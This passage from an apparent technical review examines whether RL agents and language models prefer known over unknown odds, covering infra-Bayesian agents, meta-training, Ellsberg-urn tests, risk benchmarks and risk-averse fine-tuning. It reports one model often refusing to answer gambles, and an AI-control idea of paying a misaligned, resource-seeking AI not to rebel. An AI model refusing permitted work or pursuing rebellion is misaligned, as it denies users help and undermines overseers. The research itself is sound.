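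They also consider scoring a policy by applying a risk measure to its return across a probability distribution over possible models. They show that, under fairly general conditions, if the measure depends only on the distribution of returns, the score can be calculated state by state for only three measures: the worst case, the best case and the plain average. An engineer who wants a moderately cautious measure, such as the average over the worst fifth of models, can score the whole policy at once, which brings back the hedge between red and black tickets. Or she can apply the measure again at each step, which allows a separate pessimistic view of each ticket.

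## Agents that do respond to missing information

A robust policy refuses both unknown tickets if its adversary can pick a new worst urn for each one. But the policy may learn only how to answer the offers it saw in training, and premise 5 is that the pattern carries over to new decisions. Researchers have built agents that respond to missing information in situations they never encountered in training. Some of these agents take a minimum each time they choose, and others learned caution from experience.

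### A minimum taken at every choice

A Bayesian agent gives a probability to each of its hypotheses about the world. If none is true, the agent can still become confident in one of them. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author set out in 2020, lets an agent leave some hypotheses without probabilities and judge each option by how it would do under the worst of those hypotheses. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues describe their agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) as the first working reinforcement-learning agent of this kind.

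The agent's beliefs are a set $\Psi$. Each member consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over possible histories, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. The agent values a payoff $f$ at

$$\min_{(\lambda,\mu,b)\in\Psi}\left\{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b\right\}$$

and chooses the policy with the highest value. At the start $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so the rule is maxmin expected utility.

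An engineer can combine hypotheses in a classical mixture, which gives them weights and averages them, or in a *Knightian mixture*, which puts them all in the set without weights. If she combines the urns with 3 to 7 red balls in a Knightian mixture, the agent values the tickets as a maxmin agent does and passes the three-ticket test. If she combines them in a classical mixture with equal weights, the agent values every ticket at 5 and accepts them all.

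The offset $b$ matters once the agent has observed something. A Bayesian agent discards the histories that an observation rules out. For each member of its set, an infra-Bayesian agent instead calculates what its policy would have earned in those histories, multiplies this by their probability, and adds the result to that member's $b$.

Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent is offered the red ticket or the black one. The agent can take the ticket or a sure 4, and it plans to take whichever ticket it is offered. It is then offered the red ticket. The table applies the update rule to the two extreme urns.

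| | 3 red balls | 7 red balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset from the black offer that never came | 3.5 | 1.5 | |
| Accept red | 1.5 + 3.5 = 5 | 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 | 5 |
| Refuse red | 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 3.5 |

The agent accepts, as it had planned. (It also rescales these values, which doesn't change their order.) An agent that forgot about the black ticket would compare 3 with 4 and refuse. The offset removes the conflict that Grünwald and Halpern described between plans made before and after an observation. With the offset, the agent shows a preference for known odds only when it has no hedge, for example when the red ticket was the only one it could have received.

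### What the infra-Bayesian experiments show

Aryal and colleagues first gave the agent a set with only one member, so taking the minimum over the set had no effect. In four problems with two slot machines, the agent then made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent.

In the next experiment, one machine paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first machine paid more for a long time, because past rounds carry no information about the next one. The comparison agents were Bayesians, each certain of one of the four combinations of endpoints. The first machine is better in only one of these, where it pays out with probability 0.7 and the second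 with probability 0.4. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian who spread her belief evenly over the ranges would also choose the second machine, so this choice isn't evidence of ambiguity aversion.

In their most informative experiment, an agent chooses between two machines. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the machine that pays more often also occasionally costs 1,000. A safe world doesn't have this trap. The infra-Bayesian agent gives equal weight to the two arrangements of the machines but does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always choose the machine they expect to pay more.

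| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior causes, but its caution adds regret when most worlds are safe. Each pull of the worse machine in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a median regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls. Once the agent learns which machine pays out more often, it avoids that machine, because in a risky world that machine is the trap.

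A Bayesian who expected a risky world did equally well in the risky setting, and such a belief would also explain why the agent avoided the better machine in the safe setting. The results therefore show pessimism that a single as-if belief can explain. Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor's guess about the agent's choice determines the payoffs. The agent chose optimally whatever the predictor's accuracy, but it knew all the odds, so there was no ambiguity.

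The agent's decision rule is better evidence of ambiguity aversion. The agent stores its set of hypotheses separately from the payoffs, so it can evaluate a bet it has never seen. Suppose a ticket pays 7 for red and 2 for black. On the unknown urn, its worst-case expected payoff is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.5, and the mirror-image ticket, which pays 2 for red and 7 for black, has the same worst case. On the 5–5 urn, either ticket is worth 4.5. If the alternative is a sure 4, the agent therefore refuses both tickets on the unknown urn but accepts either one on the 5–5 urn, without any training on these payoffs.

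Premise 5 is therefore true of this agent by construction, as long as the new decision involves hypotheses the engineer already entered and marked as Knightian. For an urn outside its hypotheses, the agent has nothing to take a minimum over. The current version handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only problems in which the agent's situation doesn't change from one round to the next. The agent's attitude comes from its designers, who wrote the minimum into the procedure it runs at every choice, and not from a worst-case training objective.

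*Research on Optimal Control Problem Based on Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (2025) analyses another agent with a built-in worst case. The agent controls a system whose volatility lies between two bounds. It tries fewer new actions when the upper bound rises and more when the lower bound rises, which the paper attributes to ambiguity aversion. However, where the agent's value function is concave, the worst case is always the upper bound, so the formula contains the same term as it would for an agent certain that the volatility equalled that bound.

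### What ordinary meta-training produces

Other agents learn to deal with uncertainty through *meta-training*, in which an engineer trains a network with memory on many related tasks and draws a new task for each episode. The network can't memorize the answer to any one task, so it has to learn to use what it observes within an episode.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested what such networks learn when trained for average performance. They used ten prediction tasks and four tasks with two slot machines, all simple enough for them to calculate what an ideal Bayesian would do. For example, if the coins in training have biases spread evenly from 0 to 1, a Bayesian who has seen two heads in two tosses gives heads on the next toss a probability of 3/4. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable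 from the ideal ones, and separate training runs converged to the same behaviour.

The networks' internal computations partly resembled Bayesian ones. A Bayesian calculation could reproduce the networks' step-by-step computations well, but the reverse was not always true. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep details a Bayesian discards, such as the order in which heads and tails appeared. They limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the best policy and training reaches it, which may not hold for harder tasks.

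A Bayes-optimal agent is neutral toward ambiguity. If the urns in training hold 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 red balls equally often, the agent values a red ticket on a new urn, a black ticket on that urn, and a ticket on the 5–5 urn at 5 each. It doesn't know what the new urn contains, but it uses the frequencies from training as odds. The baseline for an agent meta-trained for average reward is therefore to accept all three tickets.

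### Risk aversion from a hostile environment

In 2022, Grau-Moya and colleagues looked for changes to meta-training that would make agents sensitive to risk or ambiguity. They altered the agents' experience but kept the goal of high average reward.

For risk, they made the environment respond to the agent's own expectations. If an outcome $o$ normally has probability $T(o)$ and the agent currently values it at $V(o)$, the training environment produces it with probability proportional to

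$$T(o)\,e^{\beta V(o)}.$$

When $\beta$ is negative, outcomes that the agent values highly become rarer. This is the same exponential tilt as in the worst case under a KL penalty.

Suppose an urn holds 5 green marbles worth 1 each and 5 red marbles worth −1 each. With $\beta = -1$, the environment draws green only 12 per cent of the time, so the urn's average payoff in training is −0.76. An agent trained this way would choose a sure 0 over a draw from the urn, although the urn's true average is also 0. Because the agent can see every marble, its caution is risk aversion rather than a response to missing information.

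In the experiments, agents chose between two urns of 10 marbles each. The marbles were white, green or red, with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1 respectively. During testing, one urn held only white marbles, and the other went through all 66 combinations of the three colours. For each setting, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five agents from different random starting points and showed each agent every combination in 100 different orderings, which gave 33,000 decisions.

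With $\beta = -1$, the agents usually chose the white urn, even over many urns with a higher average payoff. They became bolder as $\beta$ rose. With $\beta = 0$, which leaves the environment unchanged, they were close to neutral. The pattern was similar when the agents couldn't see the urns' contents and had to learn about them from 20 draws.

### Ambiguity aversion from bad experiences

Grau-Moya and colleagues produced ambiguity aversion without using the hostile environment. They trained 20 networks separately on urns of white, green and red marbles. The networks gave similar values to familiar urns because they had all learned the same task, but their values differed on unfamiliar inputs, where training hadn't determined the answer.

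A second policy then learned how to respond to disagreement among the 20 networks. For each urn, it received the average and standard deviation of their estimates but did not see the marbles. Its training included blue marbles, which had not appeared in the networks' own training, with a payoff that Grau-Moya and colleagues set at −1, 0, 1 or 2. They then tested the whole system on urns with yellow marbles, which were new to every part of it.

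The standard deviation grew with the number of yellow marbles, so the 20 networks did detect something unfamiliar. As the number of yellow marbles increased, policies that had lost money on blue marbles chose the white urn more often. Policies that had gained from blue marbles became ambiguity-seeking and chose that urn less often. Results were again similar when agents had to draw marbles to learn about the urns.

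Grau-Moya and colleagues repeated the experiment in a room with 20 marbles, where the agent could walk around but saw only the tiles near it. Over 200 random layouts, with 80 steps in each, agents that had gained from blue marbles picked up more of the new grey marbles than agents that had lost from blue ones. Both groups still collected green marbles and avoided red ones, but the second, more cautious group collected slightly fewer green marbles because the grey ones were in the way.

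The cautious and the bold agents had the same architecture and the same objective of high average reward. Their training differed only in whether unfamiliar marbles brought low or high reward, so the objective can't explain why their attitudes differed.

It is less clear whether the cautious agents were ambiguity-averse in the strict sense. An agent that simply believed unfamiliar marbles had a payoff of −1 would avoid the same urns, but it would accept a bet *against* a yellow marble. Grau-Moya and colleagues didn't test this explanation by offering the agents bets both on and against yellow marbles. The second policy might well refuse both bets, since the 20 networks would disagree about each and it had learned that disagreement is a bad sign. But it also reacted to the average of the estimates, and in the room it received all 20 estimates instead of a summary, so it could have relied on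 something other than disagreement.

Disagreement between networks also indicates unfamiliar inputs, which are not quite the same as inputs with unknown odds. Suppose the 20 networks had trained on thousands of tickets for urns with 3 to 7 red balls, with each number equally common. All of them would value the tickets at 5, so the second policy would receive no warning. To make the policy cautious, an engineer would have to keep such urns out of the networks' training, or describe to the policy what is unknown, as the designers of the infra-Bayesian agent do.

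### The need for a signal of ignorance

An agent can't treat known and unknown odds differently unless something in its input or memory distinguishes them. Its policy determines its answer, or the probability of each answer, from those alone.

Suppose an engineer trains a policy that sees only the colour of a ticket. Some red tickets are for the urn with 3 to 7 red balls, and the others are for the 5–5 urn. The adversary in training can choose the worst contents for the unknown urn but cannot change the 5–5 urn. If 60 per cent of the red tickets are for the unknown urn, accepting red has a worst case of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, so the policy always takes the sure 4. If the share is 40 per cent, the worst case is 4.2, and the policy accepts every red ticket. In both cases, it cannot refuse red tickets on the unknown urn while accepting those on the 5–5 urn, because it sees only their colour.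 It therefore fails the three-ticket test, even though its objective applies the worst case only to the unknown urn.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) compared agents with and without such a signal. The agents learned to name handwritten digits. They earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.25 whenever they took an eleventh action, which amounts to asking for help. They then saw pictures of clothing or letters. An agent that relied on one network's estimates of the rewards asked for help on fewer than 2 per cent of the clothing pictures. Its network estimated the reward for each answer but not how reliable that estimate was, and one overestimate among the ten digits was enough to make a guess look better than asking for help.

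Risk aversion wouldn't have helped this agent. Mohammedalamen and colleagues point out that the reward for each answer to a picture is fixed, so an agent with a single model of the rewards sees no randomness to guard against.

Their alternative used 2,000 separately trained networks. It planned cautiously by repeatedly drawing 20 of them and improving the policy against whichever one gave that policy the lowest reward. The networks' predictions matched for the eleventh action, because its reward never varied, but differed on how to label a boot. The table shows how often the agents asked for help.

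| Pictures | One network | Many networks, worst case over all pictures together | Many networks, worst case for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | under 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | 6% | 68% |
| Digits | almost never | almost never | 2% |

The last two columns differ only in where the minimum is taken. When the worst case is taken over all the pictures together, the guesses can hedge each other, like red and black tickets, because a network that makes one guess look bad may make another look good. The most cautious agent still guessed on some letters, and many of these, such as "o", "l" and "z", look like digits.

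The signal explains how the cautious agents could distinguish the unfamiliar pictures, but asking for help there doesn't prove that they were ambiguity-averse. Someone who considered all ten digits equally likely would expect only 0.1 from a guess, so she would take the 0.25 even if she didn't mind unknown odds. However, agents that planned for worse cases asked for help more often on both kinds of unfamiliar picture, so the worst case did have an effect of its own.

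In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) applied the method to a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one, but it doesn't always observe these rewards, for example when the owner is away. A network that estimates the missing rewards often lets the robot do well without supervision. But the network can also extend what it learned about familiar plants to plants whose rewards the robot never observes, and the robot then behaves badly. The robot learned to act cautiously in such cases when its policy was trained against the worst of many networks.

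*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that assigns a negative value to novelty, as a cue to danger. The paper also mentions an earlier imitation-learning agent that refuses to act when it has Knightian uncertainty about what a human would do. A penalty on novelty could make an agent safer without giving it a preference for known odds. A strange-looking urn known to hold 5 red and 5 black balls is novel but has known odds, and an urn the agent has seen many times may still have unknown contents.

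## How language models choose when odds are known or unknown

A language model can read in a prompt that one urn has known contents and another doesn't, so it has the information an agent needs to treat them differently. This makes it easy to test premise 5, that an attitude carries over from training to new decisions. But the model could also have picked up a preference for known odds from the human writing it was trained on.

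### Ellsberg's urns in a prompt

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave Ellsberg's two-urn problem to language models released between 2022 and 2024. The model picks an urn for a bet that pays 20 dollars on red, then an urn for a bet that pays 20 dollars on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times. In all 400 answers, the model chose the urn with known odds for both colours.

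In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested open models including Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. The models chose between a known urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an unknown urn with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Only a red ball won the prize, which varied between trials. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo3-7B seemed neutral because its choices mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the options. Qwen3-8B behaved erratically, and its answers changed when it wrote out its reasoning first.

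Tak and colleagues also measured how Qwen3-4B handles known odds. When it reasoned before answering, it chose a gamble over a sure payment almost exactly when the gamble had the higher expected value. It treated a stated probability of 30 per cent as 30 per cent, and 200 dollars as twice as good as 100. Yet it strongly preferred the urn with known odds. Risk aversion can't explain this, since both urns offer the same prize.

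Worst-case training is an unlikely explanation too. No developer in either study is known to have trained these models on a worst-case objective. Bini and colleagues list all twelve of their models as trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model toward answers that people rate highly. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, and Brekelmans and colleagues showed that such a penalty has a worst-case interpretation. But in that interpretation, an imaginary opponent changes the scores of the model's answers, not the contents of an urn.

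In a third study, Helzner gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choices among Ellsberg-style gambles and among insurance claims to estimate how closely their choices followed expected utility. His statistical model assumes that the agent has a single belief about the odds, so it can't represent a steady preference for known odds, and he rules out using it as a test of ambiguity aversion. He explains that maxmin expected utility would be hard to substitute because his estimation method needs a smooth formula, and a minimum over several beliefs changes abruptly when the worst belief changes.

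### A preference that costs nothing

As with Ellsberg's 50–50 urn, choosing known odds in these prompts costs nothing if the model thinks the colours are equally likely. With a 30-dollar prize, both bets then have an expected value of 15 dollars. If the word "unknown" makes one option sound slightly worse, the model could pick the other every time, even if it wouldn't give up any money for known odds.

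Bini and colleagues classify choosing the known urn for both colours as irrational. This pattern rules out a strict preference based on a single belief, but an agent that considers the colours equally likely and always breaks ties the same way would also produce it. Tak and colleagues offered no bet on black, so a model in their study could have chosen the known urn because it expected fewer red balls than black ones in the unknown urn.

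A small change to the prompt would remove the tie, as Kuzmics and colleagues did with their 49 white balls. If the known urn held 24 red balls and 26 black ones, a bet on red would be worth 14.40 dollars, and a model that chose it for both colours would be paying for known odds. (The bet on black would need a matching urn with 24 black balls.)

The way the models generated their answers may also exaggerate their preference for the known urn. Tak and colleagues always took each model's most probable next word, so a slight lean toward the known urn can produce the same answer every time. Bini and colleagues let the answers vary, but at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and a setting of 0.5 squares the odds between two answers. They also discarded unlikely words once the likelier ones made up 90 per cent of the probability. If a model would normally choose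 the known urn 76 per cent of the time, squaring the odds raises this to about 91 per cent, and the cutoff then removes the other answer. A model that favours the known urn by about three to one could therefore give the same answer a hundred times in a row.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by recording the probability the model gives to each answer. They would then see how much the preference weakens as the known urn gets worse, instead of only a sudden drop from 100 per cent to zero.

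### Imitation of human text

Ellsberg's urns appear in textbooks, lecture notes and popular articles, often with the statement that most people prefer the urn with known odds. A model could learn the preference from these, or from people's general remarks about avoiding the unknown. Bini and colleagues suspect that RLHF adds to this, because it rewards answers that people like.

Their wider results fit this account. They asked six questions about preferences, including the one about the urns, and ten about beliefs, such as whether small samples are more variable than large ones. Newer models were about 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give the typical human answer to the preference questions, and about 41 points more likely to give the correct answer to the belief questions. A more capable model can work out the correct answers to the belief questions. Because the preference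 questions have no correct answers, better imitation of people can make a model's choices on them more human.

The models' reaction to advice is more direct evidence. In one variant, Bini and colleagues told the models to act as rational investors and also gave them a summary of the biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people. Adding the summary lowered the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points compared with the instruction alone. The models seem to have treated the summary partly as a guide to how they should answer. However, these questions involved known odds, so the result doesn't show that the same thing happens with the urns.

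Models that simply reproduced the range of human choices would sometimes favour the unknown urn or show indifference. Near-unanimous choices could still come from imitation, however, because sampling at a low temperature turns a majority view into a unanimous one. A better test would disguise the problem by replacing the unknown urn with a delivery firm whose punctuality has never been recorded, and the known urn with a firm that is late exactly half the time. The models' preference should weaken if it depends on recognizing Ellsberg's experiment and persist if it reflects a general dislike of unknown odds.

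The emotional tone of a prompt can also change a model's choices. Baillon and colleagues found in 2016 that sadness made people less averse to ambiguity. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to pretend to be sad, it chose the known urn slightly more often. They also tried *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the numbers inside the network as it runs. A vector associated with sadness made Qwen3-4B choose the known urn less often, particularly when the prize was large. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so a measured rate of choosing the known urn describes the model only under the conditions of that test.

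### Risk attitudes of frontier models

More recent models have mostly become neutral toward risk. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They repeated each offer 50 times and estimated the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. Among the full-sized OpenAI models, this amount was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

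Mikaelson and colleagues count a switching point of 9.49 tokens as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble's expected value is 10. The sure amounts rise in whole tokens, so a model that chooses the gamble over 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 has a switching point of about 9.5. Smaller models changed less regularly from version to version. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 had a switching point of 7.06 tokens, below the 8.97 of an earlier model of that size, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

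The newest models from several companies gave very consistent answers. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimated value of the gamble varied by less than 0.04 tokens between repetitions, and rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Claude Opus 5 varied by 0.31 tokens, and its valuation shifted by 1.46 depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but these figures measure variation, so they show the opposite.)

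Opus 5 was also more risk-averse than the other frontier models and responded more to the subject of the decision. Opus 5.5 was even more extreme and often refused to answer. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't inevitably lead to risk neutrality. They worry that models may be moving toward two extremes, refusing too much or treating every decision as arithmetic regardless of legal or moral limits.

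Under an expected-value rule, the size of the stakes makes no difference. A model that takes an even chance of 20 tokens over a sure 9 should also take an even chance of 20 million over a sure 9 million, though many people would refuse the larger gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the size of the payoffs, who received them and whether they were money, tokens or computer chips. They found that many of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, respond surprisingly little to these changes and choose by expected value.

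Every gamble in the benchmark had a stated probability of one half, so none of this settles how these models treat ambiguity. The table compares the three designs with the three-ticket test.

| Study | Unknown odds | Known odds | Cost of choosing known odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bini and colleagues | Red and black | Red and black | None |
| Tak and colleagues | Red only | Red only | None |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | No | Yes, against a sure payment | Not applicable |

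Together, the studies include most parts of a three-ticket test, but none combines bets on both colours with a price. The frontier models' risk neutrality would make the full test easy to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol should choose a known-odds ticket worth 5 over a sure 4, so if it refused both the red and black tickets on the unknown urn, neither risk aversion nor a tie could explain the refusals. The test would need to count refusals to answer separately, since a model that declines to gamble on principle hasn't chosen the sure payment.

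### Training models to be risk-averse

Engineers can give a model an attitude more directly, by training it on examples or descriptions of that attitude. Two studies from 2026 did this with risk aversion. Both were motivated by Thornley and MacAskill's proposal for limiting the damage a misaligned AI could do. If such an AI wants resources and is risk-averse, people may be able to pay it to cooperate.

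The studies aim for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar. Suppose an AI could rebel with a 10 per cent chance of gaining a million dollars and otherwise get nothing. A risk-neutral AI would want more than 100,000 dollars to give this up. An AI with the target attitude values the chance at

$$-100\ln\left(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-10{,}000}\right) \approx 10.54,$$

so 11 dollars would be enough. For the same reason, no coin flip between a prize and nothing is worth more than 69 dollars to it, however large the prize.

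*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier of the two studies, in which Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of training a model to be risk-averse. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 1,000 worked answers to low-stakes gambles. A variant replaced 300 of these with questions in which the best options were exactly tied. In preference optimization, the model learned from 600 pairs of answers to favour the risk-averse answer over the one with the higher expected value. Zhang and colleagues also tried activation steering. The risk aversion learned through supervised fine-tuning carried over partially from small payoffs to enormous ones.

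One benchmark question shows how demanding this transfer is. The model has 70,000 dollars and must choose between two gambles. The first has a 14 per cent chance of losing everything and otherwise gains 28,000 dollars. The second has a 22 per cent chance of losing everything and otherwise gains 890,000 dollars. The second has an expected gain of about 679,000 dollars, compared with about 14,000 for the first, but the target answer is the first. At these stakes, the possible gains have almost no effect under the CARA formula, which values the gambles at losses of about 69,803 and 69,849 dollars. The choice therefore depends on which gamble has the smaller chance of losing everything.

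Dhoot and colleagues used *character training* instead. They wrote a "constitution" of 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the CARA formula. The teacher was a copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt. The student, which didn't see the constitution, wrote responses to 960 open-ended situations about topics such as personal finance and research computing. The teacher then assigned a probability to each word of those responses, and training moved the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

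This procedure is called *distillation*. Its objective measures how much the student differs from the teacher on average, and includes neither a worst case nor a payoff from any gamble. The risk aversion comes entirely from the constitution, so the same objective would make the student reckless if the constitution encouraged recklessness.

The training situations also excluded the benchmark's format, a choice between two options with numerical probabilities. Any success on the benchmark therefore had to come from a more general disposition than answering that kind of question.

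### How far the trained attitude carries over

Dhoot and colleagues trained two sizes of Gemma and two of Qwen. The Gemma students came close to matching their teachers on the main benchmark, but the Qwen students improved early and then levelled off at a lower rate. In the Gemma models, the attitude transferred strongly from money to hours of computing time, and more weakly to lives saved and to money for a user.

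Other tests changed the form of the decision, for example by hiding it inside a larger task, requiring the model to act through a software tool, or replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". Averaged over four such tests, the best students on the two Qwen models made the target choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods. On Gemma, those methods did as well as character training or better. The training method that carries over best to new wording is therefore not always the one that does best on familiar questions, and which method that is depends heavily on the model.

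When the models had to divide a budget freely, those trained on worked examples often reused the answer template from their training and mistakenly put the whole budget into the gamble. By contrast, on gambles close to the point where a CARA agent would switch, the larger Gemma student answered without calculating and was too cautious every time.

A student like that could look ambiguity-averse in an incomplete test because it might refuse the red and black tickets on the unknown urn. But it would probably also refuse the ticket on the 5–5 urn at prices a CARA agent would accept. A student that learned CARA perfectly would value all three tickets equally if it considered the colours equally likely.

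The formula can also conflict with the rest of the constitution. One of the statements is a promise never to give up a plainly good bet to avoid a tiny chance of loss. But an agent that follows the formula will refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 700 dollars, however large the prize, because $0.001 \times e^{7}$ is above 1. The statement and the formula lead to the same choices at small stakes, so a high score there doesn't show which one a model will follow at large stakes, where it can't follow both.

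Training the attitude also had the side effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues found that describing a trait as part of the model's identity generally worked better than giving it a procedure to follow, and that adding more worked gambles to the constitution usually made the students less risk-averse.

A model can sometimes describe an attitude that it learned only from choices. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on economic decisions that consistently favoured the riskier option, without any text describing that tendency. The model then described itself as risk-seeking. This suggests that training created something more general than a habit of picking certain answers. However, a self-description is only more text from the model, so a tester would still have to check it against the model's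 choices.

Activation steering can change a model's choices without further training. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-2-9B choose 3,000 times between gambles with prizes of 0, 50 and 100 dollars. They used these choices to estimate the model's preference for each gamble, then found a direction in its internal activity that tracked the estimates. Adding this vector made the model choose riskier options, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. Steering also changed how dangerous the model judged real-world acts such as forging a signature. A vector built from words associated with risk and safety had little effect on the gambles, so the direction that affected choices differed from the direction for talking about risk.

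These methods could be adapted to ambiguity. A constitution could state that the model accepts fair bets at known odds but requires a discount when the odds are unknown. The test that replaces numbers with words could be used to check the result. Suppose a model values a ticket that pays if a "likely" event happens as much as a ticket with a known 60 per cent chance of winning, and values a ticket that pays if the event doesn't happen as much as one with a known 25 per cent chance. If the model assigned the event a single probability, the two figures would add up to 100, so the missing 15 points would measure its aversion to vague odds. Dhoot and colleagues' test can't show this, because it doesn't compare tickets for and against the same event.

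### Fine-tuning against the worst responses

Other fine-tuning methods have an explicitly cautious objective but say nothing about gambles. Ordinary RLHF scores a model by the average quality of its responses, so many good answers can offset an occasional harmful one. Risk-averse RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores the model by CVaR, the average over its worst responses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give the objective as

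$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\right], \qquad G(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $Y$ is the model $\pi$'s response to it, $r$ is the response's score, and the last term penalizes $\pi$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This objective focuses on the worst responses the model might write, whereas Oren and colleagues' topic CVaR focused on the worst topics in the training text.

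Suppose that, after the penalty, 90% of one model's responses to a medical question score 8 and 10% score −20, while a second model's responses always score 5. The first model has the higher average, 5.2, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ its tail score is −20, so risk-averse RLHF ranks the second model higher. The uncertainty is about which response the model will write, and those probabilities are known exactly because the model defines them, so the objective contains no unknown odds.

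In principle, it may not even change the model. The policy with the best average of $G$ makes $G$ the same for every response, because the penalty exactly cancels the differences in score, as in the earlier example with two actions. Its average over the worst tenth of responses then equals its overall average. No policy's tail average can exceed its overall average, so this policy also has the best tail average for every $\alpha$.

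Premise 2, that a worst-case objective yields a different model, is therefore false for a policy that can take any form and is trained to the optimum. Real networks meet neither condition, so $\alpha$ can still matter in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a single model that accepts $\alpha$ as a setting, so a user can ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. They report that it performs about as well as separate models trained for each level of risk. Setting $\alpha$ through the model's parameters gave more reliable control than describing it in the prompt.

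These experiments scored text written by models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. No published study appears to have offered a model tuned in this way a choice among gambles, and the objective gives little reason to expect a particular result. The model can choose either a sure 40 dollars or a coin flip for 100 without writing anything harmful, so a scoring program that looks for harm might rate both answers equally. Caution about harmful text could still spread to gambles, as risk aversion spread from money to computing time in the character-trained models.

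Such an experiment could use three copies of one model. An engineer would tune the first for average reward and the second for the reward on its worst responses, using the same prompts and scoring program. The third, trained to be risk-averse about gambles, would show whether the test can detect a known attitude. Each copy would then choose between each of the three tickets and a range of sure payments, with each offer in a separate conversation. The tester would swap the colours and the order of the options, rewrite some of the urn choices as everyday decisions, and record the probability of each answer.

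If the second copy accepted lower sure payments than the first for all three tickets, tuning against harmful text would have made it more risk-averse. If it accepted lower sure payments only for the two tickets on the unknown urn, the tuning would have made it more ambiguity-averse. The comparison between copies matters because, judging by the results with Ellsberg's urns, the model may already prefer known odds before tuning.
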